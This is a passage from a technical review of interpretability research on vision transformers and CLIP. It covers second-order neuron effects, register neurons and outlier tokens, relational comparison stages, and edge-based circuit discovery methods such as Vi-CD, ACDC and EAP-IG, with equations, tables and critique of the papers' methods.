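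The smaller gains are harder to interpret because the experiment has no control with randomly chosen components. When Gandelsman and colleagues removed random heads from OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the best of five attempts raised worst-group accuracy by almost seven points. The gains of 3.7 points in Swin and MaxViT could therefore have little to do with location. They could also be small because the analysis divides these models into 134 and 156 components, compared with 65 for DeiT and DINO, so ten components are a smaller share of the model. DINOv2 already made few background errors, so its small gain is weak evidence of where it represents location.

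## Neurons and layers that act through later layers

CLIP's MLP blocks have almost no direct effect on its class scores, because what they add to the class token hardly changes from image to image. They could still strongly affect the scores by changing what later layers compute. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) traced one such route, in which a neuron writes to the patch tokens and later attention heads carry the result to the class token.

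### From a neuron through later heads to the output

Neuron $n$ in layer $l$ writes a fixed vector $w^{l,n}$ to each token $i$, multiplied by its activation $p_i^{l,n}$ there. Each later head passes this on to the class token through its attention weights $\alpha_i^{l',h}$ and its matrix $W_{VO}^{l',h}$. Adding this up over all later heads and all tokens gives the neuron's second-order effect on the embedding of image $I$:

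$$\phi_n^l(I) = \sum_{l'=l+1}^{L}\sum_{h}\sum_{i}\, p_i^{l,n}(I)\,\alpha_i^{l',h}(I)\; P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}.$$

The full version in the paper also accounts for layer normalisation. Ignoring that, $P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,w^{l,n}$ is a fixed vector for each head, and the image determines only the number that multiplies it. Suppose the neuron's activation is 2 on one patch and 0.5 on another, and the class token gives these patches attention weights of 0.6 and 0.1 in a later head. Through that head, the neuron adds 2 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 1.25 times the fixed vector.

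The sum holds the attention weights fixed, so it leaves out a neuron's influence on where later heads attend. It also leaves out routes through later MLP blocks or through more than one head. Neurons in the last layer have no second-order effect because no attention block follows them.

Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the second-order effects of one layer's neurons at a time in OpenAI's ViT-B/32. ImageNet accuracy fell most for layers 8 to 10 (counting from 0), just before the attention layers with the largest direct effects. In a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION data, the drops were smaller and spread over more layers.

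For layer 9 of the ViT-B/32, they compared this with an ordinary mean-ablation of the neurons, which also changes what the later layers compute:

| What the ablation removes in layer 9 | ImageNet accuracy afterwards | Variance along one direction per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order effects | 29.6% | 48.2% |
| All indirect effects | 52.3% | 11.0% |

The ordinary ablation removes more but does less damage. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute this to self-repair, in which later components partly make up for a missing one. The additional routes that the ordinary ablation affects could also explain some of the difference. In either case, 52.3% measures the altered model's performance, while 29.6% indicates how much information normally travels by the second-order route.

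### Rare effects along one direction

Each neuron has a sizeable second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated each neuron's effect on all images except those where it was largest, accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy dropped significantly when they mean-ablated the effect only on the 100 images where it was largest.

The effects of a single neuron also lie close to one line in the shared image-text space, although the formula does not guarantee this. A neuron in layer 9 of the ViT-B/32 reaches the class token through 24 later heads, each with its own fixed vector, so its effect could point in many directions. Replacing every neuron's effect with its average plus a multiple of one direction barely reduced accuracy. That direction accounts for only about half of the variance, so the rest apparently matters little for ImageNet classes, though it might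 matter for other tasks.

One direction per neuron is easy to compare with text. Gandelsman and colleagues approximated each direction $r$ as a weighted sum of text embeddings,

$$r \approx \sum_{j} \gamma_j\, t_j,$$

using an algorithm that selects a small number of texts from a large pool. The weights $\gamma_j$ can be negative. With 128 texts per neuron, the approximations nearly restored the original accuracy. Full image descriptions worked better than single words when the set was small, but the gap vanished for larger sets.

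### Several meanings in one neuron

The selected texts often name unrelated things. For neuron 2914 in layer 9, the top words include "motorhome", "yacht" and "cabriolet", and the images with the largest effects show both cars and boats. Its top descriptions also mention a pinstriped suit and a Bullmastiff's neck folds. Other neurons are more coherent. The top words for neuron 4, for example, include "snowy" and "frost", alongside "closings" and "advent".

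Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. If one neuron writes towards both "deer" and an unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog might make CLIP more likely to answer "deer". To test this, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 that best separated dogs from deer and collected the words that contributed most. A language model turned these words into descriptions of scenes with a dog and no deer, and an image generator produced 100 pictures from the descriptions. The researchers then manually removed pictures that contained a deer or lacked a dog.

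On average, CLIP labelled 22.7 of these pictures "deer", compared with 0.3 when the words came from random neurons and 3.3 when they were the words closest to the difference between the two class names. For four other pairs of classes, CLIP gave the intended wrong label to only 5 to 8 pictures. The result for birds mistaken for frogs (8.0, with a standard deviation of 4.5) was barely different from the 5.0 for words chosen by similarity. The shared meanings can therefore change predictions, but usually for a small share of images.

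The directions also helped to locate objects. For each class, Gandelsman and colleagues averaged the activation maps of the 200 neurons whose directions best matched the class name. The averaged maps correctly classified 78.1% of pixels as object or background, compared with 76.5% for the heatmaps from their 2023 decomposition. They also covered more of each object than the older heatmaps, which tended to highlight the object's most distinctive parts.

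### Pairs of neurons and heads

A neuron's second-order effect adds up its routes through all later heads. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, kept these routes separate. They studied OpenAI's CLIP models with a ResNet image encoder, which is a convolutional network that ends in one attention layer. ResNets set negative values to zero after each residual addition, so the output isn't a sum of contributions from all layers. It does split exactly for the last convolutional block and the attention layer after it:

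$$v = \sum_{n}\sum_{h}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i^h\, z_{i,n}\Big)\, W_{VO}^{n,h},$$

where $z_{i,n}$ is the activation of neuron $n$ at image location $i$ and $W_{VO}^{n,h}$ is the row of head $h$'s matrix that belongs to that neuron. The RN50x16 model has about 147,000 such pairs.

Bu and Gandelsman report that one direction is enough to represent each pair, with accuracy unchanged at 70.7%. This follows from the formula, since the bracket is a single number and the row is a fixed vector. Accuracy fell to 66.9% when they represented each whole neuron with one direction, and to 70.0% with four. A neuron's contribution mixes the vectors of 48 heads, in proportions that change with the attention weights.

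Pairs also make the important routes easier to find. Keeping the same 20% of pairs for every image and mean-ablating the rest reduced accuracy by only about 5%. Keeping the top 10% of pairs gave nearly 38% higher accuracy than keeping the top 10% of neurons.

A pair of a neuron and a head can have a narrower meaning than either one alone. Neuron 624 responds to butterflies in general, but its pairing with head 21 contributes most to images of clothing with butterflies on it. The top words for head 21 alone are "slr", "vantage" and "jetta". The top words for neuron 2384 are "kobe", "alfa" and "redmond", but its pairing with head 35 is best described by "routers", which matches the images.

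Text labels can miss these distinctions. The words selected for the butterfly-clothing pair include "butterfly" but nothing about clothes, so Bu and Gandelsman had to find such cases by comparing images, with help from ChatGPT. Some pairs still respond to several unrelated things. Bu and Gandelsman count many more pairs whose top images cluster tightly than neurons whose top images do, but there are 48 pairs for every neuron, so this would be true even if pairs were no more specific on average. Transcoder features are another way to split up an MLP block's computation.

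### A few neurons that create outlier tokens

The role of some neurons has little to do with what the image shows. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet et al., 2023) reported that many large vision transformers turn a few patch tokens into outliers with very long vectors, typically in uniform areas such as sky. The class token then attends heavily to these patches, which makes attention maps hard to interpret. In models trained with extra input tokens, called registers, the outliers moved from the patches to the registers.

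In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) looked for the components that create the outliers. In OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16, the outliers appear after the MLP block of layer 6, where fewer than 10 neurons have consistently high activations at the outlier positions. In DINOv2's ViT-L/14, they appear after the MLP block of layer 17, with fewer than 25 such neurons. Jiang and colleagues call these "register neurons" and find them automatically by averaging each neuron's activation over outlier positions and keeping the neurons with the highest averages.

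Jiang and colleagues' intervention takes each register neuron's highest activation in the image, copies it to a chosen patch and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. In both models, the chosen patch became the outlier and attracted the class token's attention. They could also arrange outliers in the shape of a heart. In OpenCLIP, the same procedure failed with random neurons, even when they gave those neurons the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the vectors that the register neurons write as well as the size of their activations.

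The same intervention can move the outliers out of the image altogether, into an extra token that starts as a vector of zeros. This "test-time register" requires no training. It removed the outliers from both models, but the benefits differed:

| Measure, before → after adding the token | OpenCLIP | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the main object without labels (VOC 2007) | 30.8% → 30.9% | 32.2% → 53.8% |
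| Overlap of attention maps with the object (mean) | 34.7% → 40.0% | 38.3% → 38.9% |
| Segmentation with a trained linear layer (ADE20k) | 40.2% → 40.3% | 48.2% → 49.1% |

The same mechanism appears across two training objectives and two model sizes, but its effect on a method depends on which internal vectors the method uses. Jiang and colleagues explain that OpenCLIP's value vectors already filter out most of the background noise, so object discovery with those vectors had little to gain from removing the outliers. OpenCLIP's attention maps contained more artifacts to begin with, which probably explains why they improved more.

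### Why the model needs a place for attention

Simply switching the register neurons off damages the model. With their activations at zero, OpenCLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 71.3% to 55.6%. Jiang and colleagues then gave each head one extra key $k'$ and value $v'$, so that it computed

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^{\top}\;\; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix}V\\ v'^{\top}\end{bmatrix}.$$

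Setting $k'$ and $v'$ to the average key and value of the test-time register over 1,000 images returned accuracy to 71.3%, with no outliers in any layer. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so even a head with little to contribute must assign its attention somewhere, and a constant key and value can absorb it as well as an outlier token does. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (2025) supports this explanation by showing that masking the original outliers in CLIP and DINOv2 causes other tokens to become outliers in their place.

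Outlier tokens also contain information about the whole image. A linear classifier trained on DINOv2's outlier tokens reached 84.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.6% for the class token and 73.3% for a patch near the centre. But the attention-bias result suggests that OpenCLIP's zero-shot classification doesn't need this information, because the replacement key and value were the same for every image.

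The information probably comes from the class token. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) tracked DINOv2's ViT-L/14 layer by layer on 100 images. The background patches that later drew excessive attention first attended strongly to the class token in layers 13 to 15. Their vectors grew sharply around layer 17, and the class token's attention to them rose around layers 18 to 20.

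To test whether the early attention causes the later growth, they capped how much any patch could attend to the class token and redistributed the excess to the other tokens. The average length of the affected patches' vectors fell steadily as the cap tightened, from 523 with no cap to 173 with a cap of 0.1 and 124 with the attention fully blocked. The average for ordinary background patches fell only from 54 to 49. Even with full blocking, the affected patches' vectors were more than twice as long as ordinary ones, so attention to the class token is a major cause but probably not the only one. Ma and colleagues report broadly similar trends in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14. Recording the register neurons while blocking this attention would show whether it activates them.

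Whether a model forms outliers depends on more than its training objective. In *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) found outliers in a small supervised DeiT-III and in OpenCLIP's Base model, but not in DINO or DINOv2's Base model. They also report that DINOv2's Large model has attention artifacts without correspondingly long vectors. They may have missed the long vectors because they measured after the final layer, where Jiang and colleagues found that vector lengths drop in this model.

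Other image-text models have related problems. *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found more severe outliers in SigLIP2 and had to apply test-time registers repeatedly. In CLIP's ResNet, Bu and Gandelsman found that the class token always attended heavily to the last image token, although that token had no outlier features. Fewer than 18 neurons controlled this attention.

### Comparing two objects in stages

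Following a computation across layers can also show how a model compares objects. In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned vision transformers to judge whether two objects have the same shape and colour. In a harder version, the model sees two pairs of objects and judges whether both pairs have the same relation, so the answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. The objects come in 16 shapes and 16 colours on a white background, and each fits exactly within one patch or a block of four.

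In CLIP's ViT-B/16, the heads in the first six layers mostly move information within each object. Attention between the two objects then peaks in layer 6 in the simpler task. In the harder task, it peaks in layer 5, followed by attention between pairs of objects. Lepori and colleagues call the first stage, within objects, perceptual and the second, between objects, relational. After layer 6, most of the objects' attention goes to background patches, which may serve as registers.

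Attention patterns alone do not show what the tokens represent, so Lepori and colleagues edited the token representations. They trained an intervention to find a subspace (a set of directions in the residual stream) that carries colour but not shape. For example, if an image shows two objects of the same shape in different colours, the correct answer is "different". Copying only the colour of a suitable object from another image onto one of them should make the two match. The other image's correct answer was also "different", so copying its answer would not have produced "same".

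These edits worked for both colour and shape in the early layers but failed from layer 5 onwards, where the model apparently no longer relied on the separate object representations. Copying from the wrong object in the other image also failed. This control matters because an intervention trained to change the answer could succeed without isolating colour.

Lepori and colleagues then placed artificial vectors in the colour or shape subspace of both objects. Identical vectors should produce "same" even if they correspond to no real colour or shape. The intervention worked best for sums of two real representations and less well for averages of two. It had limited success with vectors that matched only the statistics of real ones, and none with random vectors. The comparison therefore extends beyond the objects seen in training, but not to arbitrary vectors.

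They also found one direction for "same" and another for "different" in the harder task. Adding the appropriate direction to a pair's tokens in layer 5 reliably reversed the model's judgement of that pair. In deeper layers, a linear classifier could still predict the judgement from these tokens, but editing them no longer reliably changed the answer.

### How pretraining changes the stages

Lepori and colleagues repeated the analysis with other kinds of pretraining. MAE, a masked autoencoder, learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The last column shows how models fine-tuned on the simple task performed on photorealistic scenes without further training.

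| Pretraining | Images, millions | Two stages | Harder task, test accuracy | Photorealistic scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 | Clear | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 | Fairly clear | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 14.2 | Loose | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| MAE | 1.28 | Absent | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 | Absent | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| None | 0 | Absent | 50.1% | 49.9% |

They suggest that the amount of pretraining data matters more than the objective. The difference between DINO and DINOv2 supports this, and the two models also differed in the layer-removal experiments. But the six models differ in several ways at once, and nobody varied the amount of data while keeping the objective fixed.

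Two clear stages are neither necessary for a high test score nor sufficient for generalisation. MAE lacked the stages but did better on the harder task than the ImageNet model. DINOv2 showed both stages on the photorealistic scenes but scored at chance.

Training from scratch gives stronger evidence that the stages help. Lepori and colleagues added two losses, one encouraging separate representations of shape and colour, the other encouraging the sequence of attention patterns. On the harder task, either loss alone left test accuracy between 50% and 55%, while both together raised it to 94.1%. On the simple task, either loss alone raised accuracy from 76.5% to about 94%.

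*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) tested a related ability by training a classifier to tell whether two patch tokens belong to the same object. Always answering "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. Large DINOv2 models exceeded that by more than 16 percentage points, supervised and CLIP models exceeded it by less, and MAE performed poorly. MAE's result is consistent with its lack of a perceptual stage. However, the models may not use the information the classifier detects, which is a limitation of trained classifiers in general.

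### What heads transmit when information is expensive

A simple comparison between patches also turns out to be among the most useful things that attention can transmit. Murphy trained versions of a tiny ViT with 36 heads in which every head had to pass its output through a noisy code $z$ before writing to the residual stream. The training loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}} + \beta \sum D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid\Delta)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0,I)\big),$$

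where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the usual classification loss and $\Delta$ is what a head would have written to one patch. The sum runs over all heads and patches. The KL divergence sets an upper limit on how much information the code carries, and $\beta$ sets the price. A head that sends the same message to every patch pays nothing.

One nat of information (about 1.4 bits) for every ten patches raised accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points over the model without attention, and one nat per patch added about 2 more points.

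At the highest penalty, $\beta = 10$, only one head transmitted anything, and 99% of patches received less than 0.5 nats from it. The head seemed to mark patches that belonged to a repeated pattern. To test this, Murphy took 1,024 patches and pasted 4, 16 or 64 copies of each elsewhere in the same image. The head's signal shifted further with more copies. Models trained from two other random starting points developed a similar head. At $\beta = 4$, four heads were active. One responded to copies in the same way, but another that Murphy tested did not.

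This head is in the last layer, so it is the first to transmit only in the sense that it stays active under the highest penalty. Murphy's models were also small, had no class token, and were trained with this penalty, which ordinary training does not use. Repetition may therefore be the useful signal that incurs the smallest penalty, but not the first thing that attention computes in CLIP or a standard classifier.

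## Circuits made of connections between heads and MLP blocks

A neuron's second-order effect includes only routes from the neuron through a later attention head to the class token. Researchers choose this kind of route in advance, so they learn nothing about the others. An edge-based circuit search instead starts with every connection between components and removes those not needed for a behaviour. Żukowska and colleagues call their version Vi-CD (Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery) and tested it on a supervised ViT-B and an OpenCLIP ViT-B/32.

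### What connections add to a list of parts

Suppose ablations show that a head in layer 3, a head in layer 7 and the MLP block in layer 9 all matter for the prediction "zebra". The early head might detect stripes and pass that information to the later head, which moves it to the class token, where the MLP block turns it into evidence for "zebra". Or the two heads might detect stripes and hooves independently, and the MLP block might combine the results. The ablations would identify the same components in both cases. To tell the cases apart, a researcher has to cut the connection between the two heads while leaving both heads in place, which keeps the stripe information from reaching the class token in the first case but has no effect in the second.

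The distinction also matters for repairs, such as breaking the link Yeo and colleagues found in CLIP between backgrounds and kinds of bird. Cutting one connection could break that link without removing a whole head, if the graph is fine enough to isolate the connection.

An earlier paper, *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024), traced dependencies between learned features across the layers of InceptionV1. Vi-CD instead uses the graph of heads and MLP blocks developed for language models. A head in layer 2 can send information directly to a head or MLP block in layer 11 through the residual stream, so the graph needs an edge for each such pair.

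### Counting the edges

The most detailed common version of this graph gives each head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. Żukowska and colleagues simplify this by giving all the heads in a layer one shared input node. Each earlier component then has a single edge to the whole attention block, although each head still has its own outgoing edges.

Take a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, and number the layers from 0. Each layer adds 13 senders (12 heads and an MLP block), and the starting embeddings count as one more. The number of edges is then:

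| Receiver | Edges into layer $l$ | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Shared attention input | $1 + 13l$ | 870 |
| MLP block | $1 + 13l + 12$ | 1,014 |
| Logits | – | 157 |
| All | – | 2,041 |

Each MLP block has 12 extra incoming edges because it also reads from the 12 heads in its own layer. Giving every head its own input would multiply the 870 edges into attention by 12, for a total of 11,611 edges in the graph. Giving every head separate query, key and value inputs would multiply the 870 by 36, for a total of 32,491. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports the same total for GPT-2 small, a language model with the same layout, which confirms the counting rule.

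The figure of 2,041 follows from Vi-CD's edge types and excludes the fixed links from each shared input to its 12 heads. Żukowska and colleagues cap each search at 900 visited nodes, but the graph has only 170, counting the shared inputs, the embeddings and the logits. Either the cap never takes effect or it counts repeated visits.

The shared input greatly reduces the compute needed for the search, but it makes each edge less informative. For example, an edge from a head in layer 3 to the attention input of layer 7 doesn't show which of the 12 heads in layer 7 use the early head's output. It also doesn't show whether the early head influences where those heads attend, through their queries and keys, or what they copy, through their values. A search on this graph therefore couldn't confirm the stripe example, in which one particular head takes input from another.

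Each edge also covers all the image's tokens at once, which number 50 in OpenCLIP's ViT-B/32 (one class token and 49 patches). The circuit therefore doesn't show whether an edge carries information about the zebra's head or its legs.

Percentages of edges are hard to compare across graphs for the same reason. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) found a circuit in GPT-2 small for a task that involves comparing years. It has 68 of the graph's roughly 32,000 edges, or about 0.2%. One edge into an attention block in Vi-CD's graph stands for 36 edges in theirs, so a Vi-CD circuit that keeps 5% of the edges can't be compared directly with this 0.2%.

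### Zebra photographs without the zebra

For each class, Żukowska and colleagues take 128 images that the model classifies correctly and pair each with a painted-over copy that shows only background. The pairs come from ForAug, a dataset based on ImageNet photographs.

Edges inside the circuit carry the signal from the original image, and all others carry the signal from the painted-over one, so if the circuit is empty, the model gives the same answer as it would for the painted-over image.

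A component that responds only to the grass behind the zebra writes nearly the same vector in both runs. Swapping one vector for the other hardly changes the logit, so the search removes the component's edges. Żukowska and colleagues intend this because they want circuits for objects rather than background cues.

Painting over the zebra leaves the savannah in the image, so edges outside the circuit still carry information about the background. A circuit's high accuracy therefore doesn't show that its edges could recognise zebras by themselves. Background alone can be strong evidence of the class, as Vilas and colleagues found when they removed the object's tokens from a supervised ViT, so the useful baseline is the accuracy of the empty circuit, which is the model's accuracy on the painted-over images.

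This design also prevents Vi-CD from finding the shortcuts that cause many errors, such as classifying a bird by the water behind it. To find those shortcuts, a researcher could keep the bird and change the background, and the same search would then retain the edges that carry information about the water. Inpainting either the bird or the background can leave artifacts, and the search would include any component that responds to them in the circuit.

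### Removing edges one at a time

Vi-CD adapts ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, which works backwards from the output:

1. Start with the full graph as the circuit.
2. Go to the logits and take one of their incoming edges.
3. Replace what that edge carries with the vector from the painted-over image, and run the model.
4. If the measure changes by less than a threshold, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise put it back.
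5. Repeat this for the other incoming edges, then move to earlier components and do the same.

Let $\ell_c(E_C)$ be the target class's logit when only the edges in $E_C$ carry the original image. If the measure is the signed change in this logit, as seems most likely, the search drops an edge $e$ when

$$\ell_c(E_C) - \ell_c(E_C \setminus \{e\}) < \delta.$$

The search measures the effect of removing each edge against the current circuit rather than the full model, so each decision takes earlier removals into account. Suppose two edges carry the same evidence for stripes, and either one is enough for the full zebra score. Removing the first leaves the score unchanged. Removing the second as well would lower it a lot, so the search keeps the second edge. A method that tested each edge separately in the full model would measure no effect from removing either one and might remove both.

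Which of the two edges survives depends on the order of the tests. Conmy and colleagues reported one case in which the order affected their results. A retained edge is therefore evidence that the model can use that route, but a missing edge is weak evidence that the model doesn't normally use the missing route. Repeated searches for the same class return somewhat different circuits.

### Estimating the effect from gradients

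Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, developed for language models, estimates all the effects together. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, it computes

$$s_{uv} = \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\bigg|_{x}.$$

The first factor is how much the vector on the edge would change, and the second is how sensitive the logit is to the receiver's input. Two forward passes give the first factor for every sender, and one backward pass gives the second for every receiver. The researcher then ranks the edges by absolute score and keeps as many of the highest-ranked ones as desired.

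The estimate assumes that the logit responds to the whole change at the same rate as to a tiny one. Suppose the zebra logit rises with the amount of stripe evidence until it reaches 1 unit of evidence, then stays flat. The original photograph has 2 units and the painted-over one has none. Removing the evidence lowers the logit by 1, but the slope at 2 units is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

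*Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) to address this problem. It averages the gradient over $m$ points on a straight line between the two inputs:

$$s^{\mathrm{IG}}_{uv} = \big(r_u(\tilde{x}) - r_u(x)\big)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial \ell_c}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_v}\bigg|_{\tilde{x}+\frac{k}{m}(x-\tilde{x})}.$$

In the example, the slopes at 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75 units are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change of 2 units gives the correct effect of 1.

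Because the map from patches to tokens is linear, a point halfway between the patch embeddings of two images corresponds to an even blend of the images, such as a photograph with a half-transparent zebra over the painted background. The model has probably seen few such images in training, so its gradients on them may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs.

Even in language models, the gradient estimates can be poor. Syed and colleagues compared EAP's scores with the true effects of patching in a small model that completes documentation for Python functions, and found a weak correlation ($R^2 = 0.27$). EAP still recovered circuits found by hand better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks.

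### How sparse the circuits are

Żukowska and colleagues ran EAP, EAP-IG and Vi-CD on the same graph, with random removal of edges as a lower bound. They measured how often the circuit alone gave the right class. To find circuits, they used only images that the intact model classified correctly, so the full graph has 100% accuracy on those images, even though OpenCLIP's overall accuracy is much lower.

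| Method | Model runs needed | Supervised ViT-B | OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vi-CD | At least one per edge | Near-full accuracy with under 10% of edges | High accuracy with very few edges |
| EAP-IG | A few per gradient step, with 3, 5 or 10 steps | Needs far more edges for similar accuracy | Low accuracy until it keeps a much larger share of edges |
| EAP | Two forward, one backward | Close to random removal | Worse than EAP-IG |

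On Vi-CD's graph, 10% of the edges is about 200. The paper describes Vi-CD's circuits as roughly ten times sparser than equally accurate ones from EAP-IG, the best of the other methods. If Vi-CD needs 5% of the edges, EAP-IG needs about half. Using more gradient steps made little difference.

The result reverses the ranking that Syed and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different things. Syed and colleagues tested whether a method selects the edges of a circuit that researchers had already described. No such reference circuit exists for "zebra" in a ViT, so Żukowska and colleagues tested whether the selected edges preserve the model's answer. Gradients may also be less reliable for the images, because painting over an animal changes many patches at once, while the language tasks change a few words.

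Some of Vi-CD's advantage may come from how it chooses edges rather than from measuring their effects more accurately. EAP usually ranks edges by absolute score, so an edge that lowers the zebra logit by 0.3 ranks equally with one that raises it by 0.3. Keeping the first edge uses part of the edge budget and makes the correct answer less likely. Vi-CD removes that edge because its threshold is signed. Ranking the gradient scores by sign as well as size would show how much of the tenfold difference remains.

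A circuit without the edges that suppress "zebra" can classify zebra photographs correctly while omitting part of how the model distinguishes zebras from horses.

The paper is inconsistent about which classifier it used for OpenCLIP. It mentions a linear probe (a classifier trained on the model's embeddings) in the caption for these results, but a zero-shot classifier built from text embeddings in its descriptions of the set-up and the experiments on pairs of classes. The zero-shot classifier is almost certainly correct. It also fits better with the intact model's 57% accuracy on clean ImageNet images, since trained probes on CLIP embeddings usually do much better than that. The supervised model uses its own classification head.

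The number of classes is also unclear. The main text refers to circuits for each ImageNet class, which would mean 1,000 classes. But the appendix refers to the ten classes of Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, and lists thresholds for 20 classes. The benchmark probably covers only tens of classes.

Both models therefore contain compact circuits of this kind, which suggests that neither training on labels nor training on captions is necessary for them. The results don't show which objective produces sparser circuits, because Żukowska and colleagues tuned the thresholds separately for each model and the models learned from different data. This OpenCLIP model was trained on DataComp, a web-scale set of image-text pairs, and the supervised model on ImageNet.

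### Overlap between related classes

To compare the circuits of two classes, Żukowska and colleagues divide the number of edges that the circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Jaccard similarity measures how much two circuits overlap, from 0 if they share no edges to 1 if they are identical. In OpenCLIP, the circuit for Pembroke corgis overlaps much more with the circuit for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit overlaps most with those for rifles and assault rifles, and little with the animal circuits.

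Circuit size affects these numbers. Two random circuits that each keep a share $p$ of the edges have an expected similarity of about $p/(2-p)$, which is 0.05 for circuits with 10% of the edges and 0.33 for circuits with half of them. If one circuit has 100 edges and the other 300, their similarity cannot exceed 0.33, even if the larger one contains the smaller one. The OpenCLIP thresholds are almost all the same for dog breeds but higher for some object classes. Dog circuits might therefore be closer in size to each other, which would raise their similarity slightly. That is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since the weapons also group together.

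Two circuits can share an edge that carries different information in each. For example, a connection from a head in layer 5 to an MLP block in layer 8 could carry information about fur for a corgi and metal for a revolver. Low overlap also does not prove that two circuits use different mechanisms. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* found that, in language models, moderate overlap between two circuits did not predict whether they used the same mechanism, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* argues that different circuits can reflect one mechanism.

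A more direct test would run the Pembroke circuit on photographs of Cardigan corgis and measure the Cardigan logit. If the circuit works about as well as the Cardigan circuit, the model can use the same connections for both classes. If it fails despite the high overlap, the Cardigan logit depends heavily on the few edges that differ.

Jaccard similarity cannot show whether the supervised model and OpenCLIP share circuits, because head 3 of a layer in one model has no particular relation to head 3 in the other. *Cross-Model Circuit Discovery* (Thasarathan, Kowal and colleagues) avoids this problem by building circuits from features learned jointly for two models.

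### The cost of testing every edge

Vi-CD has to patch each edge at least once. With 2,041 edges and 128 images, a search for one class at one threshold runs the model on an image at least 261,000 times. It would take almost six times as many runs if each head had its own input, and 16 times as many with separate queries, keys and values. The number of edges also grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. A ViT-L, with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 10,225 edges even with shared attention inputs, and each run takes longer. Żukowska and colleagues leave efficient discovery in the largest models to future work.

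Syed and colleagues suggest using EAP first and then ACDC on the edges that remain, which improved results on the one task where they tried it. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (Mondorf, Wang and colleagues, 2025) similarly uses EAP-IG scores as the starting point for a more compute-intensive search in language models. In vision transformers, this first step might save little compute, because if EAP-IG has to keep half the edges to preserve accuracy, the second search still has about 1,000 edges to test.

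Newer gradient methods might be a better first step. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes relevance patching, which needs only one backward pass and replaces the gradient with a signal that preserves total attribution from one layer to the next. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) calls EAP-IG the current state of the art but argues that its scores do not always rank edges by their effects, and proposes an alternative. Żukowska and colleagues did not compare Vi-CD with either of these newer methods.

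Another option is to learn the whole circuit at once. *Sparse but not Simpler* (Zhang, 2026) attached an adjustable switch to each of many small units in a supervised DeiT-III B/16, including individual dimensions of the queries, keys and values. Gradient descent then searched for the smallest set of units that still identified one class when the others were mean-ablated. This gives a much finer graph than Vi-CD's and doesn't require a separate test for each connection. Mean-ablation removes the image's background from the unused units, so the circuit has to supply any background evidence the model needs.

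Zhang applied the method to 100 ImageNet classes in the original model, which had 83.7% accuracy, and in a version with 70% of its weights set to zero, which had 80.4%. Circuits in the sparse version had about 2.5 times fewer edges but a similar or higher share of active units. If an edge here is a non-zero weight between two active units, removing 70% of the weights at random would by itself leave about 3.3 times fewer edges. The smaller reduction fits Zhang's conclusion that pruning redistributes the computation without isolating simpler parts. A circuit can therefore have few edges because the model has few connections, rather than because the model recognises the class in a simple way.

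Few other studies in 2026 have scored edges between whole components in models that process images. *Readout is not Recovery* (2026) applied edge attribution patching to a vision-language model that outputs object positions as coordinates. The clean input was an ordinary image, and the corrupted input was the same image with 40% of the relevant content covered. Only 27 of 100 candidate examples met the criteria for scoring, and they were used to score 37,800 edges.

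The study ranked the edges by their effect on three sets of internal dimensions: those most closely tied to the coordinates, the remaining dimensions, and a random selection. Removing up to 100 of the top edges had a similar effect on the model's performance under all three rankings. The coordinate-based ranking did the most damage at 100 edges, but the order reversed between 100 and 200. Many of the top edges therefore seem to matter for the output in general rather than for coordinates specifically. This is a reason to compare a class circuit with circuits for other classes, as well as with random edges.

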